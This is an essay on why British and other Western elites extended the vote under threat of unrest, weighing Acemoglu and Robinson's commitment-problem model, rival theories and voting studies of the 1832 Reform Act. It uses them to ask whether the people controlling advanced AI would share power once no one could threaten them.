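# Why rulers conceded reform under threat of unrest, and what would move them if AI removed the threat

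## What did rulers concede, and why does it matter for AI?

During the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, most Western countries moved from government by a small propertied class to government by parliaments that nearly all adults could help elect. Most of the people who passed the necessary laws had benefited from the old arrangement, and scholars of democratization have long asked why they did it. One influential answer is that rulers widened the vote because they expected revolt if they refused. That answer also bears on how the people in control of very powerful AI would treat everyone else once nobody could revolt against them.

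Britain is the standard case, and the standard quotation comes from Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister whose government passed the Reform Act of 1832. "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution," he told the House of Lords, and said he was "reforming to preserve, and not to overthrow". *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), by the economists Acemoglu and Robinson, who turned the fear explanation into a formal theory, quotes a version of these words at second hand and dates them to 1831. Hansard, the official record of parliamentary debates, dates them to 22 November 1830, about three hours after Grey took office. He was answering the Earl of Radnor, a fellow reformer who wanted a much bolder plan and had warned that a timid one would spread "consternation and dismay". So on that occasion Grey was explaining to a more radical ally why he would stop short,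 not frightening conservatives with talk of the mob. In the same debate he rejected universal suffrage and promised to put down the disorder in the farming districts with "severity and vigour".

### Who gave up what

An *elite* is the group that holds political power before a reform. In Britain in 1830, this was mainly the landowners who dominated both Houses of Parliament. Wealth alone did not make a man part of it. The Marquess of Lansdowne, a member of Grey's new cabinet, complained that the great commercial and manufacturing interests had no direct connection with the legislature. In Acemoglu and Robinson's simpler model, the elite and the rich are the same people. The *franchise* is the right to vote, which the 1832 Act extended to part of the middle class. The word also means the body of people who have that right, who made up about one man in six after the Act.

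A *concession* is something an elite gives up, such as money, property or votes, to avoid a worse outcome. Between 1949 and 1953 the government of Taiwan redistributed about a quarter of the land, and the governor, Ch'en Ch'eng, explained that the authorities had feared the Communists would exploit unrest in the villages. The Reform Act is an unusually clear example because its supporters gave this kind of reason in public. Macaulay, the historian and Whig politician, told the Commons that he backed the bill as "our best security against a revolution", and argued that Parliament had to admit the people it could safely admit if it wanted to keep excluding the rest. A ruler who gives something away without fearing a worse outcome has not made a concession in this sense, and much of the historical argument is about whether rulers ever do so.

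A *credible threat* is one that the people making it could carry out and would find worth carrying out. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a revolt by the poor always succeeds, but in quiet periods it would destroy everything worth taking, so the elite can ignore the possibility until conditions change.

A *secure elite* is one that could keep power without making a given reform. The House of Commons of the 1850s looks like an example. Lord John Russell tried several times to introduce further reform, but the House was mostly hostile because, in the words of a historian quoted by Acemoglu and Robinson, "it saw no need for it". Rulers can be wrong about how secure they are, but they act on what they believe, so evidence about their beliefs matters as much as evidence about what the crowds could have done.

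Britain's elite gave up its monopoly in stages over almost a century. Basu, Boix and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing from Within*, a study of how members of Parliament voted on reform, give these figures for the electorate:

| Stage | Share of adult men with the vote |
|---|---|
| Before the 1832 Act | 11.8% |
| After the 1832 Act | 17.4% |
| After the 1867 Act | 33% |
| After the 1884 Act | about 55% |
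| After the 1918 Act | all men (and most women aged 30 or over) |
| After the 1928 Act | all men, and women on equal terms |

The starting figure is less certain than its decimal place suggests. An earlier abstract by Basu and colleagues put the share who could vote before 1832 at under 5%, which would mean the first Reform Act more than tripled the electorate. On the later figure, the Act increased it by only about half. The later figure comes from the fuller paper and is probably safer, but how large the 1832 Act looks depends heavily on which figure is used.

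By another measure the Act was modest. Acemoglu and Robinson put the electorate after it at 813,000, with some 23 million people still without the vote, and they count 123 constituencies with fewer than a thousand voters, where patronage could continue much as before. Pennington, in *British Prime Ministers*, a *History Today* article on Grey, says the Commons and Cabinet of 1833 were, if anything, more exclusively aristocratic than those of the 1820s. Grey had got what he asked for, and his class lost out only later, as one extension of the vote followed another. Historians and economists dispute how much of that sequence fear of unrest can explain.

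### The long reflection

The connection with AI comes from a proposal in moral philosophy. William MacAskill, then a philosopher at Oxford, described a future stage of history he called the *long reflection* in two podcast interviews in 2018, and *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects the main passages. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and took ethics seriously, yet defended slavery, and argues that people today are probably making equally serious mistakes without noticing. A civilization that spread to other stars with its present values would take those mistakes along, possibly for billions of years. MacAskill therefore wants humanity first to reduce the risk of extinction almost to nothing, and then to avoid any irreversible project while it works out what is worth doing. He imagines perhaps ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, which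 he compares, given the time available, to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career.

Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the idea part of a larger strategy in his book *The Precipice* (2020). *What is existential security*, a post made up largely of extracts from the book, lists his three phases as reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Ord uses "existential security" to mean that the risk of extinction, or of some equally permanent ruin, is low and stays low. Proposals for the length of the long reflection, collected in the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, range from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to MacAskill's suggestion of a million years.

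In MacAskill's version, AI would do moral philosophy by producing arguments and perhaps new kinds of experience for people to learn from, but people would still judge what is right and wrong, at least for a long time. He thought it would be reckless to tell very capable systems to find out what is right and then do it. On where society should be heading, he said "the key thing is to punt it", meaning to put the question off until people can answer it well.

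For years it was unclear whether the long reflection should come before or after superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), though the order matters a good deal. The question came up again in July 2026, when Dai (2026) proposed a related idea under another name in *The Long (Self-)Correction*. Dai objects that "reflection" makes the problem sound like a shortage of thinking time, when humans are also bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and driven by status, and can't safely oversee powerful AI until they have corrected some of this. Dai asked Ord which order he had meant, and Ord replied in the discussion under the piece that he had pictured the long reflection coming before superintelligence and thought MacAskill had too.

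In a January 2026 essay for Forethought, the research group where he now works, MacAskill proposed that after superintelligence we should aim for what he calls *viatopia*. This is an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be.

In Ord's sequence, people deliberate while governments and companies still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so those outside the ruling group keep whatever leverage they have now. If people leave the hard questions until after the AI transition, that leverage may be gone.

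### Who would convene it?

A plan to settle questions of value later depends on someone opening the discussion when the time comes. The *controllers* are the people who decide what the most capable AI systems do. They might be a government, the heads of a company or some mixture. *Opening deliberation* means that they let people outside their own group take part in deciding which values shape the future, with some effect on the result. The last condition excludes participation that the controllers can simply ignore. On the day Grey spoke, for example, Lansdowne presented a petition from Glasgow asking for reform, but Parliament remained free to do nothing about it.

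Controllers who are content with the world they have arranged may see no reason to go further. Without being malicious, they might think the important questions already have answers, expect a wider discussion to be slow and quarrelsome, or simply never get to it. A promise to think things over later is therefore worth most when the people who inherit the decision would have done so anyway. Lukas Gloor made a related point in a 2018 essay, which MichaelA also excerpts, criticising the argument that humanity should concentrate on surviving and leave moral questions to wiser descendants. He wrote that if modest, philosophically careful altruists end up in charge, most of the bad futures will already have been avoided, but he did not think such people were the most likely to be in charge.

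The early steps of the plan make this harder. According to the EA Forum entry, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson argue that nobody can bring existential risk close to zero without making large, irreversible decisions about matters such as global governance and space settlement, which are among the decisions the long reflection was meant to examine. In his reply to Dai, Ord accepted that removing every trap and only then reflecting is a simplification, though he still thinks the order is roughly right. Even if he is correct, somebody has to make the early decisions, and they will hold a great deal of power before the wider discussion begins.

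MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, write that humanity is very unlikely to reach a near-best future by default and will need people who try hard to bring one about. On this view, a lot depends on the motives of whoever is in charge.

Past refusals could be reversed. Russell's attempts at reform failed in the 1850s, but Parliament passed a second Reform Act in 1867. *AGI and Lock-in* gives reasons to doubt that the same would hold with advanced AI. It argues that such AI could make possible extremely stable institutions pursuing almost any set of values, partly because it would allow whole minds to be preserved, whereas earlier societies lost something each time they passed their values to a new generation. If that is right, controllers who declined to open deliberation might never face the question again.

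### The inference under test

The worry that rulers without fear will not share power rests on two premises. The historical premise is that past elites gave up power only because they faced a credible threat. The AI premise is that advanced AI will free those who control it from any such threat, because machines could do the work, fighting and policing for which rulers have always needed large numbers of people.

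Acemoglu and Robinson call the threat of revolution "the major factor", not the only one, in extending the vote to poorer people in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. They allow that changing values, competition within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably all contributed, especially to votes for women. If they are right, rulers without fear would share power less often, or share less of it. That is bad news for anyone relying on a long reflection, but other motives might still lead rulers to share some power.

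Showing that unrest came before reform also doesn't prove that it caused the reform, because nineteenth-century Europe had so much unrest that almost any law followed a riot. The cases that can test the link are those in which a frightened elite refused to reform and those in which a secure elite reformed anyway.

Even if ordinary people could no longer threaten those who control AI, the controllers might still fear one another, foreign governments or their own staff. Those fears could push them to share power, though not necessarily with the public.

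A clear case of a secure elite giving up real power would refute the historical premise as it stands, because it would show that rulers can share power without being afraid. It would not be enough to show that the people in control of advanced AI would do the same, since that also depends on what moved the secure elite and whether the same thing could move the people in control of AI.

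## Why would rulers give away votes instead of money?

A ruling class that expects a revolt can try to buy it off by cutting taxes on bread, raising wages or handing out relief. Giving people the vote looks much worse for the rulers, because a poor majority that can vote will tax them every year from then on. Acemoglu and Robinson built their model in 2000 to explain why frightened rulers might extend the vote instead of giving money.

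Their explanation is based on a *commitment problem*, which arises when nobody believes a promise because the people making it could later break it without consequence. They argue that granting the vote avoids this problem, which a promise of future payments would have.

### How the model works

The poor are more than half the population, and the rich elite begin with all the political power. Everyone owns some capital, meaning land, equipment and skills combined, and each rich person owns more of it than each poor person. Capital earns income at a rate A in the open market, where the state can tax it, or at a lower rate B at home and off the books, where it can't. The government can levy only one flat tax on all income and must share the proceeds equally, so any tax shifts income from the rich to the poor. If the tax rate rose above (A − B)/A, people would earn more by moving their capital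 off the books and the revenue would vanish, so nobody wants a higher rate.

Every period runs in the same order:

1. Everyone learns whether this is a dangerous period, in which a revolt would be worth something to the poor, or a quiet one. The chance of a dangerous period is q, whatever happened in the period before.
2. The rich decide whether to give the poor the vote. If they keep power, they set the tax.
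3. The poor see what the rich have done and decide whether to revolt. If they now have the vote and do not revolt, they set the tax.
4. People put their capital to work and collect their incomes.

In this model, every revolt succeeds. A revolt leaves the rich with nothing and destroys part of the economy, so the poor divide only the share μ of the capital that survives. In quiet periods μ is zero, and in dangerous periods it is higher. So q measures how often the poor are a threat, and μ measures how much they would gain by revolting. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that q will be low where the poor are badly organised.

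The model makes some strong assumptions. The poor act as one body, because anyone who stays out of the revolt can be denied a share of the spoils. The rich cannot take back the vote once they have granted it, and they cannot use force to put down a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson allowed for force in later work, and it changes the results a good deal.

### An example

In a made-up example, A is 1 and B is 0.6, so the highest workable tax is 40%. The population and total capital are each set to 1. The poor are 80% of the population and own 0.25 each, which leaves 4 for each rich person, sixteen times as much. The discount factor is 0.9, meaning that people value income in the next period at nine-tenths of the same income now. A steady income that lasts forever is therefore worth ten times one period's income. In dangerous periods μ is 0.4.

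A poor person who never receives anything from the rich earns 0.25 a period, which is worth 2.5 over a lifetime. After a revolution, the surviving 0.4 of the capital is shared among 0.8 of the population, so each poor person gets 0.5 a period, worth 5.0 over a lifetime. In a dangerous period the poor will therefore revolt unless the rich offer them something.

Suppose the rich offer a single payment, funded at the top tax rate of 40%. Each poor person pays 0.1 in tax and receives 0.4, a gain of 0.3 that brings their lifetime total to 2.8, which is not nearly enough. If the poor have the vote, they choose the same tax in every period, which raises their income to 0.55 per period and their lifetime total to 5.5.

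| What happens | Lifetime value, poor person | Lifetime value, rich person |
|---|---|---|
| No concession and no revolt | 2.5 | 40 |
| One payment at the top tax rate, then nothing | 2.8 | 38.8 |
| Revolution | 5.0 | 0 |
| Democracy | 5.5 | 28 |

Democracy costs each rich person 12, which is a lot, but revolution would cost 40.

### Why the payments stop

The rich would prefer a permanent tax of one third to democracy. The tax would give the poor an income of 0.5 a period, worth 5.0 in total, which is the least they would accept to stay quiet. It would leave each rich person with 3 a period, worth 30 in total, compared with 28 under democracy. The rich would gladly promise this tax during a crisis.

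In the first quiet period, a revolt would win the poor nothing, and the rich still set the tax. Each rich person can gain 1 immediately by cutting it to zero, so they cut it. The poor can foresee this, and will count only on the payments they expect in dangerous periods. In the example, a policy of paying the maximum whenever there is danger, and nothing otherwise, is worth 2.8 + 2.7q to a poor person, which reaches 5.0 only when q is about 0.81. Unless more than four periods in five are dangerous, payments can't prevent a revolution, even if the rich sincerely mean to keep paying.

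The vote works because it takes the decision about tax away from the rich. In a democracy the *median voter*, the person in the middle when voters are lined up by the tax they want, is poor and keeps choosing the 40% tax even in quiet periods, when the poor could not threaten the rich. In a dangerous period the poor have *actual power*, which comes from things like numbers, weapons, money or organisation. The vote gives them *formal power*, which comes from law and institutions and, in the model, lasts after the danger has gone.

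The poor do better if they can remember who cheated them, but this doesn't remove the problem. The main version of the model rules out such memory, since both sides respond only to the present situation. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson let behaviour depend on the past. If the rich stop paying in a quiet period, the poor refuse any payment at the next threat and insist on the vote. Fear of this keeps the rich paying something in quiet periods, and the cutoff drops, in the example from 0.81 to about 0.44. When threats are rarer than that, the punishment is so far off that the rich prefer to cheat and accept it.

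The vote is also a weaker promise when it is easier to withdraw. *A Theory of Political Transitions* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2001) drops the assumption that democracy lasts forever and allows the rich to stage a coup. In this model, the threat of both revolts and coups is greatest in recessions, when people have less income to lose. The poor would like to prevent a coup by promising moderate taxes, but they cannot commit to this because they will want to raise taxes again once the recession ends. Taxes are higher in more unequal democracies, so the rich there have more reason to stage a coup. In Argentina, one of the paper's examples, universal male suffrage took effect in 1912, a coup ended democracy in 1930, and the country regained and lost democracy twice more before it returned in 1983.

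Some transfers also outlast the crisis that produced them. A government can stop poor relief in a week, but taking back land from the families farming it is much harder. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, at about the time of Taiwan's reform, and Acemoglu and Robinson note that both countries stayed fairly equal and became democracies only much later. They explain this with a version of the model in which people can invest. If an early transfer is big enough to let the poor start building up capital, inequality stops growing and the rich can buy off later threats too. So early transfers that are hard to reverse can replace the vote.

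### A rare threat wins the vote, a constant one wins welfare

The model predicts that the poor win more political power when they are rarely a threat. If they are nearly always dangerous, both they and the rich know that the rich will have to pay again next year, so the promise of payment is believable. Poor people who are dangerous only once in a generation have to get something permanent, such as the vote, while they can. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) points out that most theories connecting unrest with democracy predict the opposite, that the best organised poor will win the most political power.

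In the example, if q is 0.9, the rich can keep the peace with a tax of about 37% in dangerous periods and no tax in quiet ones. They stay in power, and each of them ends up with 30 at the height of the danger. If q is 0.1, payments are worth only 3.07 to a poor person, and the rich have to concede the vote.

The paradox is about what the rich give up when a threat arrives, and less about when democracy comes. If q, the chance of a threat in each period, is 0.1, the first threat takes ten periods to arrive on average, and the rich pay nothing until then. If q is 0.3, it takes a little over three. So where threats are fairly rare, societies that face them more often get the vote sooner. The relationship reverses only at higher values of q.

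Acemoglu and Robinson use the example of Germany under Bismarck, who became chancellor of the new German Empire in 1871. Germany had a strong labour movement and by far the largest left-wing party in Europe, the Social Democratic Party. Britain and France had no comparable socialist party, yet they extended the franchise, while Germany got the beginnings of a welfare state. Acemoglu and Robinson quote one historian's judgement that Bismarck's main aim in creating it was "to avoid revolution through timely social reform".

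The comparison is suggestive, but Germany is an awkward example because its rulers gave away votes as well as money. After 1870 every German man over 25 could vote for the imperial parliament, on paper a wider franchise than Britain's. But the elite kept those votes from mattering. Parliament could not appoint ministers or discuss foreign policy, and landlords controlled how people voted in the countryside. Acemoglu and Robinson reasonably decline to call this a democracy.

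Germany became a full democracy in 1919, after its army collapsed. The model can accommodate this, because even a constant threat produces the vote if the rewards of revolt rise far enough. When the threat is nearly constant (q = 0.9 in the example), payments are worth at most 5.23 to the poor. If the rewards of revolt (μ) rise from 0.40 to just over 0.42, revolution is worth more than that, and only the vote can prevent it. This holds only in a narrow range, because above 0.44 revolution is worth more than democracy, and even the vote can't prevent it.

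### The correction

In June 2018 Acemoglu and Robinson posted a correction to the original paper. It concerns Proposition 1, described above, according to which a single cutoff separates societies that respond to a threat by extending the vote from those that respond with payments.

The difficulty is that the poor's choice today depends on what they expect at the next threat. The sum 2.8 + 2.7q assumes that the rich will only ever offer money. But if the rich will grant the vote whenever there is a threat, a poor person offered money today can take it, stay quiet and get the vote at the next threat. If q is 0.5, payments alone are worth 4.15, so the poor would rather revolt. A payment now with the vote to follow is worth about 5.25, which is better than revolution, so they would accept it. But then the rich have no reason to grant the vote today or, by the same reasoning, at the next threat,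 so the poor would be wrong to wait for it.

In the example, the equations of the 2000 paper imply that waiting becomes attractive at a q of about 0.31. Below that, the next threat is too far away to be worth waiting for, and the rich always grant the vote. Above 0.81, they only ever pay. In between, any fixed plan would stop being the best choice once the other side knew it, but the equations can still be solved if each side acts unpredictably. At a q of 0.5, for instance, the rich concede the vote at about 38% of threats and only pay at the rest, and a payment provokes a revolt about 3% of the time.

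So the paradox still holds, but less starkly. As q rises from 0.31 to 0.81, the chance that any given threat will produce the vote falls steadily from certainty to zero. Between those cutoffs there is also a small chance of a revolution that the vote would have prevented, which the original result ruled out. Both cutoffs depend on the numbers used in this example.

The gap exists because the vote in this model is all or nothing. Democracy is worth 5.5 to a poor person when 5.0 would have been enough to prevent a revolution, and the extra 0.5 makes waiting worthwhile. If democracy were worth exactly 5.0, the two cutoffs would meet at 0.81 and the original result would hold.

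Dower and colleagues had already published a version of the model, in the appendix to their 2017 paper, in which the elite can grant as much or as little representation as it likes. Representation there means the probability that the majority, and not the elite, controls policy in a given period. They show that the elite always grants the least that will prevent a revolt. The majority then gets exactly what a revolt would have brought, so it has nothing to gain from waiting. The amount granted works out as

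1 − κ / (δ(1 − q)),

or zero if that is negative, where κ is the share of the economy that a revolution destroys and δ is the discount factor. With κ at 0.6 and δ at 0.9, as in the example, the majority gets control about a third of the time if threats are extremely rare. At a q of 0.1 it gets 26%, at 0.2 it gets 17%, and from one third upwards it gets nothing. (The cutoff differs from 0.81 because the appendix simplifies the economy. The majority there has no income of its own, and the elite can hand over everything in a single period.)

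The same four scholars, Paul Castañeda Dower, Evgeny Finkel, Scott Gehlbach and Steven Nafziger, replied to the correction with *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (*The Journal of Politics*, 2020). The title describes their earlier model, in which elites can grant different degrees of representation. This also makes the theory more realistic, since elites have usually shared power gradually, as Britain's did.

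Dower and colleagues tested the paradox on the local councils that the Russian government set up in 1864. They found that peasants received fewer seats in districts where there had been more unrest, as the paradox predicts. But the later spread of rural schools did not follow the pattern that the commitment explanation requires, and they concluded that some other mechanism was probably at work. One possibility they raise is that officials feared giving rebellious peasants a share in running the state.

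### Inequality and capital that can leave

In Acemoglu and Robinson's original model, inequality makes rulers more likely to extend the vote. If each poor person in the example has 0.4 of capital instead of 0.25, each rich person has 3.4. Revolution is still worth 5.0 to the poor, but they already have 4.0, so payments will satisfy them whenever q is above 0.35, rather than 0.81. At 0.5 each, they have no reason to revolt. A very equal society might therefore never democratize, because hardly anyone is demanding it.

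The political scientist Carles Boix reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2003. In Ansell and Samuels' summary of his theory in *Inequality and Democratisation*, an elite resists democracy because it fears what the median voter will take. When the median voter's income is close to the elite's, the elite has little to fear and gives way. The same change in the example also illustrates his point, because with the poor at 0.4 each, democracy costs a rich person 9.6 instead of 12.

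Both effects are real, but which one matters depends on whether the rich can hold on to power by force. In the 2000 model they can't, and they lose everything if they don't concede, so they concede however much they would lose under democracy. Once they can use force, the size of that loss affects their choice. In later work Acemoglu and Robinson therefore predict that democracy is most likely at middling levels of inequality. At lower levels few people demand it, and at higher levels the rich would rather pay for repression.

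Boix also claims that an elite should accept democracy more readily if its wealth is mobile. Owners of money or movable equipment can shift it out of a tax collector's reach, so they have less to fear from poor voters than landowners, who can't move their fields.

In the worked example, mobility acts much like a higher B, since both limit how much a government can tax before the capital disappears. If B rises from 0.6 to 0.65, democracy costs each rich person 10.5 instead of 12 and is still worth slightly more to the poor than revolution. If B rises to 0.7, democracy is worth only 4.75 to the poor, who would rather revolt. Mobile capital therefore reduces what the rich lose by granting the vote, as Boix says, but it also reduces what the poor gain from it. Acemoglu and Robinson likewise write that revolutions are harder to prevent where democracy brings the poor only limited gains.

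### Protection instead of redistribution

The simple version of the model has trouble with its own standard case. If the rich extend the vote to some people but the poor are still a minority of voters, then the tax does not change and the reform commits the rich to nothing. Acemoglu and Robinson say so in a footnote. Yet the Reform Act of 1832, which left most men without a vote, was a reform of that kind. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would allow for extensions in stages. (How much they can rest on Grey's speeches is also in dispute: Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, argues that they misread him.)

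Ansell and Samuels include a middle group in their model and reach a different account of what democracy is for. They object that Boix, like Acemoglu and Robinson, starts from a rich elite that fears being taxed by the poor. In most autocracies, they argue, the state is the greater danger, because it can seize the property of anyone outside the ruling group. The people with the most to lose are those who are getting rich without political power, such as manufacturers and merchants in a country that landowners govern. They want protection from the government.

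The model has a landed elite, a bourgeoisie that earns most of the income from industry, and the masses. Under autocracy, the landowners take a share of everyone else's income and provide nothing in return. If they grant what Ansell and Samuels call partial democracy, the bourgeoisie sets a flat tax that landowners also pay, and spends the revenue on public goods. If they refuse, the bourgeoisie can accept the refusal or rebel. It rebels when the gain from partial democracy, multiplied by its chance of winning, exceeds the cost of fighting. Its chance of winning rises with its income relative to the landowners' income.

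Land and industry affect democratization in opposite ways. The more land the elite holds, the more likely it is to win a fight, and the less the bourgeoisie will risk. As industry grows, the bourgeoisie has more to protect and a better chance of protecting it. Both changes increase inequality, so Ansell and Samuels think it is a mistake to measure inequality with a single number. They report that, across countries, unequal landholding is associated with less democratization and unequal incomes with more.

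They illustrate this with Britain in 1867 and China in 1880, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it). China's was about 0.24, because nearly all of its 370 million people were equally poor. Britain's was 0.51, and only Britain was democratizing. But the two countries differed in almost every respect, so comparing them can't show much about the cause. The British figure also fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory equally well, since that theory links the vote to rising inequality too.

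The two accounts differ more clearly over who wants the vote and what they do with it. Acemoglu and Robinson expect taxes on the rich to rise after reform, and they point out that British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. Ansell and Samuels expect the first beneficiaries to be people who already own something and who want secure property and useful public spending more than transfers to the poor. This fits the reform of 1832 better than the later Acts that gave working men the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson found little sign that the British middle classes wanted workers to vote. They quote Lord Elcho, who led resistance to reform in the 1860s, warning that democracy meant "enabling the poor to tax the rich".

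Ansell and Samuels's theory still centres on a threat. Landowners share power because a rival group has grown strong enough to fight them and might win. The masses, who in the basic version of the model can't threaten anyone, get no vote when the bourgeoisie does.

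## Did fear of revolt pass Britain's Reform Acts?

The models disagree about who wants the vote, but they all assume a ruling class that thinks it could lose a fight. There was a great deal of disorder in England in the autumn of 1830, and Parliament passed a Reform Act less than two years later. The bill could have failed at several points, and the people who decided its fate at each one were different and had seen different events.

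### From the Swing riots to the days of May

In August 1830 farm labourers in Kent began smashing threshing machines, which had taken away much of their winter work. Over the next few months unrest spread through the south and east of England. Labourers burned barns, demanded money and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". Aidt and Leon, in *Structural factors or contagion?*, count nearly 3,000 incidents. Most of the demands concerned wages, work and poor relief, and in many places the two sides settled them locally.

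The authorities were slow to stop the rest. Cox, Fresh and Saiegh (2023), in *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform*, point out that the government had disbanded most of the Yeomanry, a part-time volunteer cavalry, in 1827 and kept only 8,351 men. The authorities began a firmer effort in November 1830 and had arrested about 2,000 people by December. The courts sentenced many of them to death or transportation to Australia.

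During the riots, the Duke of Wellington's Tory government fell after losing a Commons vote on 15 November over the Civil List, the income that Parliament granted the king for civil purposes. Grey's Whigs replaced it. Their leaders had wanted a limited reform since long before the riots. Their bill abolished many "rotten boroughs", tiny constituencies where a patron usually chose the member, and gave seats to the counties and the new industrial towns. In the towns it gave the vote to men who occupied property worth £10 a year.

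The Commons approved the bill in principle by 302 votes to 301 after the debate of 22 March 1831. Grey could do little with a majority of one, so he asked the king to call an election, which became close to a referendum on reform. The reformers went from 220 to 289 of the 513 seats in England and Wales. The House of Lords rejected the bill in October, and crowds rioted in Nottingham, Derby and Bristol, where the violence was worst. In April 1832 the Lords accepted a revised bill by nine votes, then began to dismantle it in committee.

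Grey asked the king to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition, and resigned in May when the king refused. In the "days of May" that followed, reformers held huge meetings, talked of refusing taxes and urged people to withdraw their gold from the Bank of England. Wellington tried to form a government and failed. The king then recalled Grey and promised him the peers, and the Tory lords gave way because they did not want to lose their majority permanently. The bill became law on 7 June 1832.

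### Riots and the election of 1831

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, tested whether the Swing riots helped reformers win the 1831 election. The previous election, in the summer of 1830, is a useful baseline because it came before nearly all the riots. England had 244 constituencies and about 344,000 voters. The typical constituency was a small market town surrounded by farmland. Labourers had no vote, so any change in the result came from their employers, the townspeople and the patrons who controlled many of the seats.

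For each constituency, Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 km, 9.5 on average, and compared this with the share of seats that went to Whigs and to Radicals, a handful of MPs who wanted much more than Grey did but voted with him. They allowed for how the place had voted in 1826, how its MPs had voted on an earlier reform proposal, how far a patron controlled it, and its economy. Overall, the reformers' share of English seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%, or 13.7 percentage points. The study estimates the riots' contribution in three ways:

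| Method | Estimated gain for reformers |
|---|---|
| Comparing constituencies, with controls | 0.47 points per riot |
| Matching similar constituencies with and without riots | about 14 points where there was more than one riot |
| Using distance from Sevenoaks, where the riots began | 2.53 points per riot |

The claim that the Whigs owed their majority to the riots holds only on the larger estimates. Aidt and Franck say that the smallest estimate explains about half of the reformers' gain, which looks generous. At the average exposure, it comes to about 4.5 points, a third of the gain, or roughly 22 English seats. The reformers would still have had a narrow majority in England and Wales without those seats. On the matching estimate, they would have lost some 54 seats and their majority without the riots.

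The largest estimate, 2.53 points per riot, relies on the riots' spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent. Walking time from there predicts how many riots a place had, and should not otherwise have affected its vote. But the estimate implies a gain of 24 points at the average exposure, so the reformers would have lost ground heavily without the riots, even though reform had just become the main issue. The margin of error is also wide, from about 0.4 to 4.6 points per riot, and distance from Sevenoaks adds little to the prediction of riots once latitude and longitude are included.

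We can be much more confident that riots helped the reformers than in any one estimate of how much. Places that would later have riots did not favour the Whigs in 1826 or 1830, and they did not stand out in 1835 either. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no detectable effect.

Aidt and Franck think the voters feared that the labourers would become useful to radical leaders, and hoped that a modest reform would satisfy the middle-class people who might otherwise lead a revolution. The labourers got nothing from the Act. According to Cox and colleagues, it reduced the electorate in a third of the surviving boroughs, because poor voters who lived outside those boroughs lost the vote.

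The distance result fits poorly with a strict version of the threat theory. A revolution would have reached a landowner in quiet Cornwall as surely as one in Kent, and both could read about the riots in a newspaper, but only the one who had seen fires nearby changed his vote. The danger felt more vivid to him. Because the result comes from comparing places, it can't detect a fear that the whole country shared.

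### What moved the MPs

The one-vote majority came before that election, in a vote by MPs. The same two economists, Aidt and Franck, studied that vote in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), examining what made the 466 English MPs who took part more likely to support the bill. They considered violent unrest in an MP's county, peaceful pressure such as reform meetings and petitions, and what he stood to gain or lose from the new seats and voting rules.

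Party decided most of the votes. Only 45 English MPs voted against their party, 37 Tories for the bill and 8 Whigs against it. Because the study holds party constant, its findings are mainly about what influenced MPs like these.

The unrest figures come from a catalogue of 2,726 gatherings that the sociologist Charles Tilly and his team compiled from London periodicals. About 1.2 million people took part between January 1828 and the vote, more than nine in ten of them at peaceful events. When Aidt and Franck tested each kind of pressure separately, rural violence made no difference to how MPs voted, but another 10,000 participants in urban violence in an MP's county made him 24 percentage points more likely to support the bill. Crowds of that size were rare, and the average was about 1,500. Another 10,000 people at peaceful reform meetings added 2.5 points. When they tested violence, reform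 meetings and petitions together, only the peaceful kinds of pressure remained statistically significant. They conclude that fear of revolution played a secondary part in this vote.

Political advantage also mattered. MPs for the counties, where landowners were strongest, were 27 percentage points more likely to support the bill than other MPs. The bill raised the number of county seats from 80 to 144 and gave the vote to tenants whom landlords could influence. But MPs whose seats the bill would abolish were no more likely to oppose it than other MPs in their party, which is surprising if self-interest was a strong motive.

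The ranking of these causes is less firm than it sounds. Aidt and Franck also estimate how many more votes the bill would have won if every MP had faced a high level of each kind of pressure (the 75th percentile) rather than a low one (the 25th). The gain is about 10 votes for petitions, 8 to 11 for urban violence and 3 for reform meetings. By that measure, urban violence mattered about as much as petitions, though its estimate is less certain. The bill also had a majority of only one, so it would have failed if a single supporter had changed his mind. Almost anything that gained it a vote was therefore necessary to its success, even if the effect was small.

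### How the two studies fit together

The Swing riots seem to have swayed voters in the spring of 1831 but not MPs a few weeks earlier. Aidt and Franck's explanation is that many MPs spent the winter in London, even if they owned land in the affected counties, while the voters were living among the riots. The crowds MPs could see for themselves were urban. On this reading, peaceful agitation and the promise of extra seats got the bill through its first vote, and fear of rioters then helped to elect the majority it needed to go further.

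This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from how the studies measure riots. The election study counts riots within 10 km of a constituency. The study of MPs assigns each MP the total for his whole county, which could easily hide a local effect.

Neither study explains why Grey's government wanted reform in the first place, as Aidt and Franck acknowledge. They expect that Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, "but not in 1832".

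### Votes in return for police

Cox and colleagues accept that riots helped the Whigs in 1831 but give a different reason. They think people who had lost property, or had to turn out as unpaid constables, wanted a proper police force. The gentry had opposed one for more than a century because they feared it would become a tool of the king. The Whigs dealt with that fear in stages. In 1831 they put the Crown's civil spending under Parliament's control, and in 1832 they made elections harder for the king and the great landowners to manage. Then in 1835 they made towns set up police forces under elected councils. Taxpayers got votes, much as shareholders do, so that they could check how others spent their money.

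Their best evidence is that English MPs who sat for counties with more rioters were more likely to vote against Wellington on the Civil List, the vote that brought down his government. The Tory rebels' leader, Sir Edward Knatchbull of Kent, opposed parliamentary reform. Men like him wanted order, thought Wellington was failing to provide it, and let in a government that intended to change the constitution. The riots therefore helped to start the reform process through MPs who did not want to concede anything.

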